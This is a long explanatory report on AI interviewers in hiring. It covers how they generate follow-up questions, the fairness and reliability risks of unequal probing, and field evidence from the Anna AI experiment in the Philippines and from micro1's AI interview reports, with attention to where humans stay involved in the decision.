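# AI Chat Interviewers That Choose Their Own Follow-up Questions: Risks in Hiring Without Human Oversight

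## How a chat interviewer picks its next question, and why interview researchers limit probing

An AI interviewer is a language-model system that conducts a job interview by text or voice and writes at least some of its questions during the conversation. Employers usually use it early in hiring, often before any recruiter has spoken to the applicant. After the interview, the recruiter receives a report with a summary and scores. In July 2026, Roy Maurer reported for SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, that adoption was strongest where a single campaign can bring in hundreds or thousands of applicants, as in frontline and campus recruiting.

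An AI interviewer looks much like two older tools to applicants. A scripted chatbot follows questions, and sometimes branches, that someone wrote in advance. A one-way recorded interview films applicants answering a fixed list of questions, and a person or a program scores the answers later. An AI interviewer can instead generate its next question from the applicant's last answer. Maurer's example is a product from the recruitment company Joveo that asks follow-up questions that fit the conversation, rephrases questions that confuse the applicant and can switch languages partway through.

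A follow-up question, or probe, responds to what the candidate has just said. In an adaptive interview, later questions depend on earlier answers. Probes can draw out information that a fixed list of questions would miss, but they also mean that two candidates for the same job may have rather different interviews.

Estimates of how many employers use AI interviewers vary widely, and most come from companies that sell hiring software. One of these companies, Greenhouse, polled 1,347 people who recruit or manage hiring in the United States, Australia and three European countries. According to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026), 52% of employers in that poll already used structured AI interviews, and 73% either used them or planned to within a year. In Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026), 63% of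 1,200 job seekers in the United States said an AI had interviewed them, up 13 percentage points from six months earlier. Greenhouse did not define "AI interview" in that release, so the 63% may well include people who recorded a video that software scored afterwards.

Other surveys give lower figures. *Employers are Using AI to Interview You* (Mearian, 2025) reported that TestGorilla, which sells pre-employment tests, put the share of US organisations using generative AI for at least a first interview at 21%. When SHRM surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025, only 27% reported using AI of any kind in recruiting, and much of that was for tasks such as parsing resumes and scheduling interviews. Use probably grew during 2026, but growth alone is unlikely to explain a rise from under 27% to 52% in eleven months. The surveys also differ in their samples and definitions. None of these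 figures separates systems that write their own follow-up questions from systems that read out a list.

### One turn of the conversation

Commercial products are mostly closed, so the clearest example of how a chat interviewer works is the demonstration system in *Beyond the Resumé* (Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026), released as open-source code in March 2026. The system uses the language model GPT-5 both as a "judge" that scores and as an "interviewer" that asks questions.

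The employer supplies a rubric, a written standard for scoring answers. The rubrics that Stuart and colleagues tested have six to eight dimensions, such as autonomy or programming ability. Each dimension has a low, a medium and a high level, all described in ordinary language. The description of low autonomy, for example, might begin "relies on others when problems are encountered".

After the applicant answers a question, the program adds the question and answer to the transcript. The judge receives the resume, the transcript, the rubric and its own previous estimates, and returns a probability for every level of every dimension, with written reasons for the changes. In one logged case, a fraud-detection model had gone into use according to the resume, but the applicant explained in the interview that a compliance reorganisation had prevented this. The judge stopped counting the model as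 evidence of skill in delivering systems, but did not count it against the applicant, and moved a little probability from high to medium. The interviewer receives the resume, the rubric and the transcript, and writes the next question. In a real deployment, the hiring team would get the transcript and the log of every change in the estimates.

In this loop, as Stuart and colleagues describe it, no step formally marks an answer as complete. Generating the next question also determines whether the interview stays on the applicant's last answer or moves to another topic. Unless the designers ask for a reason at that point, none is recorded.

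Stuart and colleagues tested the judge, which does the scoring, on exchanges that contained no new evidence, such as an applicant repeating an earlier point or boasting. The judge passed a test if no probability moved by more than 0.04. A version that worked out its estimates from scratch at each turn passed at most 2% of these tests. Once it was given its previous estimates to start from, it passed between 87% and 100%, depending on the test. If a designer uses the estimates to choose questions, an estimate that shifts after an applicant boasts can change the rest of the interview as well as the score.

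### Choosing by judgement or by calculation

The prompt in the demonstration system tells the interviewer to draw out information that bears on the rubric, and the model uses its own judgement to choose each question. The alternative is to keep an explicit estimate of the candidate's skill and calculate which question would most reduce the uncertainty in that estimate.

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, worked out how to do this with a language model. Let θ stand for the thing to be learned (in hiring, the candidate's level on the rubric), x for a possible question and y for the answer. The expected information gain of asking x is:

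EIG(x) = H[p(θ)] − E_y( H[p(θ | y, x)] )

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, with H[p] = −Σ p log₂ p. It is zero when one level has all the probability and greatest when every level is equally likely. E_y is the average over the answers the candidate might give. So the formula gives the current uncertainty about the candidate minus the average uncertainty that would remain after the answer.

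Suppose that low, medium and high are equally likely, which is an entropy of 1.585 bits, and that the answer to some question would show for certain whether the candidate is high. One time in three, the candidate is high and no uncertainty remains. Two times in three, low and medium remain equally likely, which is an entropy of 1 bit. The average remaining entropy is 0.667 bits, so the expected gain is about 0.92 bits. The program proposes several questions, estimates the gain for each, asks the one with the highest estimate and updates its probabilities when the candidate answers.

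The formula can also be written as the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain for somebody who already knew θ. This form shows that a question can have an unpredictable answer and still reveal little about θ. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with the game 20 Questions, where the player has to guess a famous person. "European?" splits the possible people about evenly, and anyone who knew who the person was could answer it, so the gain is 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal also has an unpredictable answer (0.89), but knowing who the person is barely reduces the uncertainty (0.88), so the gain is 0.01. Job interviews have plenty of questions like that. "What did you enjoy most about the project?" will get a different answer from every candidate, mostly for reasons that have little to do with skill.

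In 20 Questions, the calculation raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simple prompting. With GPT-4o and a list of animals, the success rate was 45% with prompting and 93% with the calculation. When GPT-4o chose by its own judgement from the same kind of candidate questions, it reached 70%, so part of the benefit came from the arithmetic and not just from better candidates. These were all 2024 models, and the gap may be smaller with current ones. The answers also came from another language model. Nearly all interview answers are free-form, but Choudhury and colleagues kept to multiple-choice questions because the uncertainty in a free-form answer is hard to measure.

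Stuart and colleagues list this method as future work. Their system already produces the probabilities that the formula needs, but does not use them to pick questions. In a test with 30 simulated applicants, showing the interviewer the judge's estimates made little difference to how much information the judge gained. Showing the interviewer the rubric made a clear difference.

Stuart and colleagues' main test was also a simulation. A language model played 180 applicants, each with a hidden skill profile. After 12 turns, the judge's estimates matched the right profile, out of six, 76.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% from the resume alone. That comparison favors the interview a little, because each resume appeared once with each of the six profiles, so no resume could do better than one in six. The result does show that prompted questions can elicit usable evidence from a cooperative, simulated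 applicant. The researchers point out that real applicants bluff and ask what the question means.

Even if somebody built a chat interviewer that perfectly calculated the most informative next question about each candidate, it would not treat candidates alike. It would choose each question based on the candidate's previous answers, so two candidates would get different questions as soon as their answers differed.

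### When different questions give comparable scores

Scores can be comparable even when people answer different questions. Computerised adaptive tests give each person a different set of questions and still place everyone on one scale. They can do this because the test-maker knows how hard each question is. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which developers measure a question's difficulty on real people before it counts towards anyone's score.

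The simplest model of this kind gives the chance of a right answer as

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is now the person's skill as a number and b is the difficulty of the question. Somebody whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and somebody one unit above it has 73%. Because the test-maker knows b, a person who gets half of a hard set right and a person who gets most of an easy set right can come out with the same θ. New questions have to earn their place. In the method that *Analytically Corrected Bayesian Modularization for Local Item Calibration* (2026) examines, the test-maker mixes untried questions in among the calibrated ones, estimates each person's ability from the calibrated ones, and uses that estimate to work out how hard the new ones are.

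Test-makers can relax this somewhat. *S2A3* (Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues, 2026) lets a question in the Duolingo English Test count toward the score before its calibration is complete, but the less is known about the question, the less it affects the score. On two vocabulary tasks, scores stayed reliable even when new questions made up a significant part of the pool. The method depends on many people answering the same question. A probe that a language model writes for one candidate has no known difficulty (b), and nobody else is likely to get it in the same wording, so later interviews won't provide the answers needed to estimate it.

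Scoring every candidate against the same rubric isn't enough to solve this, because scorers often can't correct for how much a question helped. A candidate who is asked "Did you measure the result?" learns that measuring results earns points, so a 4 out of 5 after that hint is weaker evidence than a 4 without it.

Designers can also limit how freely the interviewer chooses its questions. The skill interviewer in *Equitable Evaluation via Elicitation* (2026) picks each next question from a fixed bank, so its interviews adapt but every question can still be calibrated. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026) describes a research interviewer, used outside hiring, that generates all its questions but asks every participant the same number. Each of its 246 completed interviews had one opening question and 15 adaptive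 ones.

### Probing by human interviewers

Personnel psychologists had much the same argument about human interviewers long before language models existed. Their reference point is the structured interview, in which the interviewer asks everyone the same job-related questions and scores the answers on a fixed scale. Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues (2014) reviewed the research in *The Structured Employment Interview*, using a list of 15 components of structure that includes limiting probes. They define a probe as a follow-up meant to clarify an answer or fill out an inadequate or incomplete one, and they distinguish four degrees of control: forbidding probes, allowing only limited or planned ones, encouraging as many as the interviewer likes, and giving no guidance.

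An AI interviewer told to follow up wherever it seems useful is using unlimited probing, which researchers have studied very little. Of the 17 probing conditions that Levashina and colleagues found in recent experiments, eight banned probes, eight limited them, and one left them unlimited.

The main reason to limit probing is that an interviewer who can probe freely decides what to ask and how to ask it, which lets in the interviewer's biases. Levashina and colleagues cite a 1969 experiment by Schwab and Heneman in which interviewers agreed more closely about candidates when they could not probe. At the highest level of structure described in *Structured Interviews*, guidance from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), interviewers ask every applicant the same main questions and the same probes. OPM associates more structure with higher validity, closer agreement between raters and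 less adverse impact (smaller gaps in outcome between groups), but it does not isolate the contribution of the probes.

Probing can also increase faking, although one would expect it to expose candidates who make things up. Levashina and Campion tested this in 2007 and found the increase for questions about both past behaviour and hypothetical situations. In informal conversations afterwards, applicants said they had taken the probes as a cue to which answers mattered. A candidate who says "that has never happened to me" but is pressed for an example may also invent one to oblige.

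But probing also gives candidates who are shy or speak briefly a second chance to mention what they have done, and it can help a candidate remember a better example. Levashina and colleagues think the type of probe matters. They predict that candidates will fake less if interviewers ask who can verify an achievement, ask for numbers, or make the problem harder ("What would you do if this course of action does not work?"). They also predict that interviews with planned probing will be more valid than those with unlimited probing or none, but they call the research on probing in structured interviews "almost nonexistent".

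In the meantime, they advise interviewers to use only planned, neutral probes, to probe equally across all applicants, and to probe only if an answer is clearly deficient or off track or the applicant is shy. The last two recommendations conflict, because applicants will not all get the same number of probes if only deficient answers get one. Probing equally is probably best read as using the same rule for every applicant to decide when to probe. That is hard for a language model that works by prompting, since it has to apply the rule consistently across thousands of different conversations.

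AI interviewers can keep some elements of a structured interview. They can score each answer against written anchors and keep a complete record, and the same system can question every applicant. Levashina and colleagues discuss all of these, either as components of structure or as additions to their list. But AI interviewers are less strict about asking everyone the same questions and limiting probes. It is hard to tell from research on human interviewers how this trade-off works out. Levashina and colleagues define an employment interview as one in which people ask questions aloud, and they would class a written one as a test.

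In 2023, Huffcutt and Murphy's *Structured interviews* discussed a new meta-analysis by Sackett and colleagues of predictive validity, which is how well an assessment predicts an outcome such as job performance. Structured interviews had the highest average validity of any common selection method, a correlation of .42. They also had the widest spread among the top methods, .24 in either direction, so some structured interviews predict performance very well and others barely do. Huffcutt and Murphy list the rule on probing among the things that vary from study to study, but nobody has established how much of the spread it accounts for. An employer therefore cannot assume that an AI interview has a validity of .42 merely because a vendor calls it structured.

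Huffcutt and Murphy also give one of the better arguments for follow-ups. A question about past experience is hard to answer because the candidate has to search memory, compare several episodes, choose one, recall the details and tell it well, all within moments. They suggest leading candidates through this in small steps, as lawyers do with eyewitnesses. They also worry that a capable tax accountant who seems distant will lose out to a livelier but less able rival. Patient follow-up questions might help that accountant, provided the interviewer doesn't ask the rival more of them.

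### Unequal probing: an invented example

In this invented example, two equally able candidates each score 3 out of 5 on their answers to the same opening question. They need at least 4 to advance. Each probe has an independent 50% chance of drawing out something that adds a point.

A candidate who gets no probe stays at 3 and cannot pass. With one probe, the chance of passing is 50%. With two, the candidate fails only if neither raises the score, which happens 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time, so the chance of passing is 75%. With k probes, it is 1 − 0.5^k. Two identical candidates can therefore have different chances, 75% for one the system probes twice and zero for one it moves on from after an answer.

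The example leaves out that probes can also lower a score. A follow-up may reveal that a candidate who said "I led the project" only attended the meetings, which drops their score from a 4 to a 3. If the difference in probing is random, it makes scores less reliable, so the same candidate might get a different result on another day. If it depends on something like fluency or accent, it systematically disadvantages one group. With exactly one probe each, both candidates would have a 50% chance of passing, though one might still pass and the other fail.

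### Where a person can be absent

When people say AI hiring lacks "a human in the loop", they can mean three different things. There may be no person in the conversation, so nobody can add, drop or reword a question while the applicant is still there. There may be no person doing the scoring, so the scores in the interview report come from a model alone. Or there may be no person making the decision, as when a program rejects everyone below the cut-off score and no recruiter looks at the case.

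Human involvement can differ between the conversation, the scoring and the hiring decision. In the experiment with 70,000 job applicants in the Philippines, a language model ran the conversations and people made the hiring decisions. Stuart and colleagues built a system with no person in the conversation or the scoring, but they insist that people should make the decision. Greenhouse recommends a "human review checkpoint", as Human Resources Director reported, at which a recruiter looks over the machine's scores before anyone advances or is rejected. Human review can also be nominal, and SHRM warns that hiring managers may treat a polished AI summary as if it were the decision.

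A review after the interview can catch a bad score by comparing the answer with the rubric, but it is much less useful for catching unequal probing. A recruiter who reviews the two invented candidates sees a 3 and a 4, each supported by its transcript. Neither transcript shows how the first candidate would have answered a probe, and the recruiter can find out only by going back to ask.

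## An AI interviewer tested on 70,000 job applicants in the Philippines

The best evidence that an AI interviewer can choose its own follow-up questions and still be consistent comes from call-centre hiring in the Philippines. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a field experiment that compared human recruiters with a voice agent called Anna AI in interviews for real jobs. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, so the experiment tests AI interviewing but not automated hiring.

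The detailed figures on hiring, recruiters and applicants are from that August 2025 version of the paper. In the latest revision, *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) keep the main result, a 12% rise in job offers, and explain it with what they call "controlled variance".

The firm was PSG Global Solutions, which recruits staff for other companies and is a subsidiary of the outsourcing group Teleperformance. The jobs were entry-level customer-service posts paying about $280 to $435 a month. PSG received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, and 67,056 of them qualified for an interview. Using proportions set by PSG, a computer then assigned 40,103 to Anna and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and gave the remaining 13,396 a choice between the two.

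### One guide for Anna and the recruiters

Anna and the recruiters worked from the same guide, which lists up to 14 topics, including the applicant's commute, career goals, work history and pay expectations. Recruiters can tailor their questions and follow-ups as long as they cover the essentials. If an applicant has a gap between jobs, for example, the recruiter asks about it.

Anna's software turns the applicant's speech into text. A language model, fine-tuned on thousands of earlier interviews, selects the next question or follow-up, and a synthetic voice reads it out. The program gives the model the job description again at every turn and blocks anything off-topic or against the rules.

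This gave Anna less freedom than the open-source demonstration system, whose model writes every question from a rubric. In the public registry entry for the trial reported in *Voice AI and Job Interviews*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) describe Anna's side as "a scripted conversation" that copies recruiters' questions and follow-up strategies. Anna probably had some freedom in how to follow up but little in choosing the interview's topics.

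Applicants assigned to Anna got the same invitation as those assigned to a human recruiter, and it did not mention AI. When the call began, Anna introduced itself as an AI recruiter and told them that a human recruiter would review the recording and make the final decision.

After the interview, applicants took a half-hour test of English and analytical skills. A recruiter reviewed the transcript, the recording and the test scores, rated the interview from 1 (poor) to 3 (good), and decided whether the applicant was good enough for an offer. There were usually enough vacancies that recruiters compared each applicant with a standard rather than with other applicants.

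### More offers and more people starting work

The August 2025 version gives these results for everyone assigned to Anna or to a recruiter:

| Share of all applicants in the group | Anna AI | Human recruiter | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 9.73% | 8.70% | +12% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% | +18% |
| Still employed after one month | 5.42% | 4.62% | +17% |

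For every 1,000 applicants, Anna's group had about ten more job offers, ten more people starting work and eight more still employed a month later. These differences are too large to attribute to chance. The figures include everyone the computer assigned to Anna, even people who refused to talk to an AI or whose call crashed, and those failures lower Anna's results.

Of the 173 PSG recruiters who answered a survey, only 15% correctly predicted that Anna's applicants would get more offers, and 61% expected the AI interviews to be of lower quality.

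Of the people who started work, 82% were still employed a month later in both groups (2,172 of 2,653 for Anna and 626 of 763 for the recruiters). People interviewed by Anna were more likely to start work, but no more likely to stay once they had started. *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from Jabarian's business school, Chicago Booth, describes a 6% advantage in retention among people who had accepted an offer and started. In the paper, that 6% applies to everyone who accepted an offer, whether or not they started. It is also less certain than the results in the table, because it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level once the analysis accounts for similarities among applicants who share a recruiter.

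There is no sign that the extra hires among Anna's applicants were weaker or left sooner. Both would be expected if recruiters had gone easier on those applicants. Among people who left, about 41% in both groups left involuntarily, and the 2026 revision reports no decline in the productivity of hired workers.

It is harder to say how much of the gain came from Anna's questions, because the experiment also separated interviewing from judging. Recruiters judged the applicants they had interviewed themselves, whereas Anna's applicants were judged by a recruiter who had not been on the call. Perhaps recruiters judge more fairly when they have not conducted the interview. To find out, the researchers would have needed another group of applicants, each interviewed by one recruiter and judged by another.

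### How recruiters used Anna's interviews

Recruiters rated Anna's interviews slightly higher than their own, at 2.01 against 1.90 on the three-point scale, because they rated fewer of them as poor. Among people who applied in person, where the scores are most complete, recruiters rated 28% of their own interviews as poor but only 15% of Anna's. The share rated good was almost the same (18% and 17%). Anna's applicants did no better on the separate English test, averaging 3.15 out of 6 compared with 3.24 for the recruiters' applicants.

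But recruiters also relied less on the interview when Anna had conducted it. Jabarian and Henkel estimated how much an applicant's chance of an offer rose with each score, holding the other scores and the applicant's background constant. When a recruiter conducted the interview, an interview score one standard deviation higher (a typical-sized difference between applicants) was associated with a chance of an offer 10.0 percentage points higher. When Anna conducted it, the figure was 7.1 points. For the English test score, the figure was higher with Anna's interviews (13.7 points) than with recruiters' (11.5), though this difference is less certain and is not statistically significant when the analysis includes people who applied online.

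Recruiters who said in the survey that interviews matter more than tests discounted Anna's interviews the most. They may have distrusted the AI, or they may have trusted any interview less if they had not attended it. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because no recruiter judged an interview conducted by a colleague.

Recruiters gave more weight to the test when they were less sure of the interview, and the 12% rise in offers includes the effect of this adjustment. If a firm let a program apply a cut-off score to Anna's interviews, it would remove the recruiters who made the adjustment, and the experiment doesn't show how the quality of hires would change.

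### What "controlled variance" means

Jabarian and Henkel attribute the extra offers to Anna collecting better information. In the 2026 revision, they argue that it did so because its interviews were more structured and consistent than the recruiters' while still responding to each applicant, which they call controlled variance. When many recruiters conduct interviews, each does it a little differently, and those differences add noise to what the firm learns about applicants. PSG had 131 recruiters evaluating applicants in the experiment. A single system that follows the interview guide more closely removes some of that noise.

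In the transcripts analyzed in the August 2025 version, Anna covered an average of 6.78 of the 14 topics, while recruiters covered 5.53. Half of Anna's interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters'. Applicants also had more exchanges with Anna and used a richer vocabulary, both of which were associated with more job offers in interviews conducted by recruiters.

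More direct measures of consistency appear in *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*, an unsigned commentary on the paper's January 2026 version:

| Measure, January 2026 version | Anna AI | Human recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the guide's topics covered | 45% | 38% |
| Correlation of topic order | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Similarity of questions to the guide | 0.59 | 0.43 |

Anna kept closer to the guide on all three measures. The correlation would be 1 if every interview had covered the topics in the same order, so 0.53 means the order still varied considerably between Anna's interviews. According to the commentary, some recruiters covered 60% of the topics and others less than 40%, while Anna's coverage varied less.

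This suggests that adaptive interviews need not be inconsistent. Human recruiters adapt too, and they seem to have strayed further from their guide than Anna did. An employer that would otherwise rely on dozens of recruiters working quickly through short phone calls may well get more consistent interviews from an AI interviewer.

The transcripts are weaker evidence than the hiring results, partly because recruiters often stopped interviews early. In the August 2025 version, 25% of the recruiters' interviews ended because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough to the site, compared with 7% of Anna's. Interviews that end early cover fewer topics, so part of the gap in coverage may reflect sensible screening by recruiters. Early stopping might also explain some of the extra offers, if recruiters were cutting off a few applicants who would have turned out well.

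The transcripts also cover the two groups unevenly. The regressions in the August 2025 version use 1,891 transcripts of recruiters' interviews, or 14% of the applications in that group, and about 27,300 of Anna's, or 68%. Random assignment made the full groups comparable, but the subsets with transcripts may not be. The comparison would be biased if how a recruiter's interview went affected whether it left a transcript.

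A more important limit for follow-up questions is that none of the three measures in the table counts how many each applicant got. Controlled variance is mostly about the main questions, so the measures would miss unequal probing like the example with the two invented candidates.

The experiment also did not include a version of Anna that read out a fixed list of questions. It compared one adaptive interviewer with another, so it cannot show whether the follow-ups helped. The gains might have been as large, or larger, if Anna had asked everyone the same questions.

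Using one interviewer also has a drawback, because its errors can be consistent and still unfair. If Anna's speech recognition handles a regional accent poorly, every applicant with that accent will be affected. With 131 recruiters, an applicant who applies again may get one with different quirks.

### Applicants who chose Anna, and applicants who refused

Of the applicants who were given a choice and made one, 78% picked Anna. Anna was more convenient: the page where applicants chose said that they could schedule the AI call whenever they liked, while a human interview depended on a recruiter's availability. Empiricrafting's *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?*, a discussion of the paper, attributes the preference mainly to this flexibility. Chicago Booth's article also mentions that applicants may see an AI as fairer or more objective. The experiment did not offer a recruiter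 and Anna on equal terms, so it doesn't show how much each reason mattered.

According to the August 2025 version of the paper, 5% of Anna's interviews ended because the applicant would not continue with an AI, and another 7% ended because of technical failures. Jabarian and Henkel's cost estimates include the price of a human interview for each technical failure. An employer with no recruiters available would have nobody to conduct those interviews.

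Applicants who answered a survey were about equally likely to recommend the firm whether they had spoken to Anna or to a recruiter. They found Anna less natural but rated its ability to follow up on their answers about the same as the recruiters'. That is mildly encouraging, although applicants could judge only the follow-ups they received and had no way of knowing whether someone else got more.

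Applicants who chose Anna did somewhat worse on the tests than those who chose a recruiter, averaging 3.14 against 3.37 out of 6 in English and 47.5 against 49.8 out of 100 in analytical skills. An employer could therefore count a preference for the AI slightly against an applicant.

In a later paper, summarised in Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi used the experiment's data to model what happens when firms take applicants' choice of interviewer into account. If applicants don't know that firms do this, firms hire more accurately and stronger applicants gain, but weaker applicants lose. Even when everybody knows, weaker applicants do worse than they would if the firm assigned interviewers at random. These modelled results do not show that PSG used the choice in this way, but its recruiters could see what in-person applicants chose because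 they asked them. Applicants who think they are picking a convenient time for a call are unlikely to expect their answer to count as evidence about their ability.

### Gender, and the groups nobody compared

In the survey, 3.30% of Anna's applicants said they had felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 5.98% of the recruiters' applicants. This finding has attracted attention because it favours the AI. The difference is statistically significant but based on few people. The August 2025 version gives the counts as 62 of 1,818 and 22 of 346, or 3.4% and 6.4%, which do not quite match the percentages above.

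Only 14% of the applicants who received the survey completed it. Anna's group was three times the size of the recruiters' group but gave more than five times as many answers to this question, so the people who answered may differ between the groups despite random assignment. The question also referred to discrimination "by the recruiter". Anna's applicants had spoken to an AI and never met the person who would judge them, so some may have had nobody in mind.

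More importantly, the question measures how applicants felt, and people can lose a job to discrimination without noticing it, particularly if the interviewer discriminated by not asking a follow-up. Comparing offer rates for men and women in each group would check for this, but the August 2025 version does not report them. The researchers had the data, since they recorded applicants' gender and adjusted for it in their main analysis. About 60% of applicants were women, so there were enough men and women for a useful comparison.

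The same version gives no hiring results by age, disability or accent either. It also does not report whether calls crashed more often for some groups, or whether some groups refused Anna more often. Accent is especially important in a spoken interview for English-language jobs. The system's designers built its speech recognition for Filipino-accented English, but the paper does not report how often it made errors or for which applicants. One applicant wrote in the survey that they hoped the firm would not discriminate against them for how they spoke English.

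The experiment offers modest evidence that applicants perceive less gender discrimination from an AI interviewer. The August 2025 version of the paper has no evidence on whether Anna changed the chances of any protected group.

### Would it work elsewhere?

Anna interviewed by voice. A text chat would avoid problems such as noisy lines and misheard words, but recruiters would have no recording of how an applicant spoke. Applicants would also have time to look things up or ask another AI for an answer. The consistency results may carry over to text better than the hiring results, since the guide and the language model would work in much the same way.

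The type of job probably matters more. These interviews were for entry-level jobs at one firm. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes, and many of the questions checked plain facts such as location and availability. An interview for an engineer or a manager would depend far more on follow-ups about the applicant's own work, which make it harder to keep interviews comparable. In Chicago Booth's article, Jabarian says that current voice AI is probably best suited to high-volume, structured roles.

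PSG also hired anyone who met its standard, as long as there was a suitable opening. When applicants compete for a single job, an extra follow-up question that raises one applicant's score can keep another from being hired, so small differences in questioning would matter more than they did at PSG.

Applicants may also have been willing to talk to Anna partly because it promised that a person would decide. Nobody tested how they would react without that promise. If an employer told applicants that the AI would make the decision, more than 5% might refuse, and the rest might answer more cautiously.

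Waiting for human review slowed hiring when Anna did the interviews. Among people who applied online and went on to start work, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days in Anna's group and 2.6 days in the recruiters' group. Anna reached applicants sooner, but the cases then waited for a recruiter, and the whole process took a median of 22 days compared with 19. The obvious way for a firm to speed this up is to let the AI score the interviews as well. The firm could then no longer rely on the experiment, because humans made the decisions in every group.

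On 1 August 2025, after the study was complete, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post as PSG's Chief AI Economist and a renewed five-year partnership that gives access to the firm's data. Jabarian and Henkel disclose both in the paper and state that PSG had no role in the analysis. The main hiring results are fairly well protected against selective reporting, because the researchers registered those outcomes in March 2025, before the experiment began. Their registered plan did not include the analyses that use test scores, including the one on how recruiters weighed Anna's interviews, because they did not yet know whether PSG would share the scores.

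In a wider review, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) examined 40 works on AI in recruitment, with searches updated to September 2026. For each work, they recorded what the system was allowed to do and, separately, who had the authority to make the employment decision. They conclude that "no coded work establishes safe automated-final employment authority," meaning that none of the works showed that an AI system could safely make the final decision.

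Zhao and Wei chose the 40 works to show the range of systems and evidence, so they could have left out a relevant study. No second person coded the works independently. But the finding fits the Philippine experiment, where an AI interviewer did well at collecting information for recruiters who then listened to the recording, checked it against a test and made their own decisions.

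## micro1's AI interview reports, and how reliable machine scores are

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI interviewer on the hiring platform micro1 and reports two field experiments with applicants for real engineering jobs. As in the Philippine experiment, people made the hiring decisions, but recruiters there reviewed the recording and transcript first. Recruiters on micro1 can open both from a link but typically don't, and in these experiments they worked mainly from ratings produced by a language model.

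The program reads the employer's job description and draws up a list of skills and an interview plan. It asks one opening question about each skill, then generates follow-ups during the conversation to find out how deeply the candidate understands the subject and how they have used it. Candidates for the same job are therefore asked about the same skills but get different follow-ups. The interview takes 30 to 40 minutes and includes a short coding task for technical jobs. According to *Zara* (Yazdani, Mahajan and Ansari, 2025), the company's own account of its interviewer, the program ran mainly on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

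After the interview, a language model reads the transcript and the code and rates each skill as Not Familiar, Junior, Mid-level or Senior. The recruiter gets an interview report with these ratings, an overall score from 0 to 100, a proctoring score meant to flag cheating, and a link to the video and transcript. The prompts and the method of combining the ratings belong to micro1, and Aka and colleagues had no access to them.

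### What people still check

A recruiter uses the report to choose a shortlist, so human oversight at this stage consists mostly of reading the AI's conclusions. A hiring manager then interviews the shortlisted candidates and passes or fails them. The manager can catch candidates whom the AI rated too highly, but may never meet those it rated too low. A recruiter who doesn't read the transcript cannot tell whether a "Junior" rating reflects weak knowledge, a misread answer or a follow-up question that the AI never asked.

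The second experiment shows how much can depend on those conclusions. About 6,400 applicants completed the AI interview, and 287 of them received a "pass" label. The label required at least Mid-level on three technical skills and on soft skills, a proctoring score of at least 70%, and two years of relevant experience. Recruiters could shortlist anyone, but they concentrated on people with the label, so it worked much like a cut-off score.

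A label that depends on several ratings at once is also sensitive to small errors. Suppose a candidate deserves Mid-level on all four skill ratings, and each rating has an independent 10% chance of coming out too low. The candidate gets the label only if all four ratings are right, which happens 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time, so the chance of missing the label is 34%.

Rejected candidates learn little about what went wrong. Yazdani and colleagues publish the instructions given to the model for writing the feedback that candidates can request. The instructions call for "sugar-coated" language and exclude ratings such as senior or junior, as well as any mention of soft skills or communication. Someone who missed the label because of a soft-skills rating would not learn this from the feedback. Candidates can retake the interview with the same skills after 30 days, which offers some protection against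 one bad score if the job is still open.

### Two experiments with real vacancies

The first experiment tested whether the report helps recruiters choose candidates. Aka and colleagues advertised four engineering roles, received 4,323 applications and invited everyone to an AI interview. They then randomly divided the 1,108 people who completed it between two groups of recruiters. One group saw each candidate's resume and a keyword-based resume score, and the other also saw the interview report. Hiring managers interviewed the candidates each group shortlisted, without knowing which group had chosen them.

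The second experiment tested the whole process. It randomly split 34,493 applicants for a junior front-end engineering job into two groups before any interview took place. One group of 25,536 received invitations to the AI interview, and the other 8,957 applicants went straight to recruiters. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group for a hiring manager.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
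|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted candidates | 140 | 70 |
| Passed the final interview, resume only | 29% | 34% |
| Passed the final interview, with AI report | 46% | 54% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| Standard error | 8.5 | 11.8 |
| Approximate 95% range | 1 to 34 | −3 to 43 |

These figures count people who missed the final interview as having failed. The standard error indicates how much the difference would typically vary if the researchers repeated the experiment with similar candidates. The range in the last row extends about two standard errors on either side of the difference.

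In the first experiment, the report probably helped, but the data are consistent with anything from a gain too small to notice to one that more than doubles the pass rate. The second experiment found a larger difference, 20 percentage points, but the evidence is weaker because that difference is only seven people (19 passes against 12, in groups of 35). When the researchers shuffled the group labels at random, a difference at least that large came up about 15% of the time. After they adjusted for resume scores and other characteristics, the estimated difference rose to 26.2 points, and shuffling produced one at least that large about 3% of the time. The second result therefore meets the usual 5% standard only after the adjustment.

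The two results agree, which makes some benefit more likely than either does alone. But each recruiter in the first experiment worked in only one group. If there were only a few recruiters, some of the difference could come from one group having better ones, and shuffling the candidates would not reveal that. In the second experiment, the AI side had almost three times as many applicants to choose from, which Aka and colleagues estimate could account for up to 4.5 of the 20 points.

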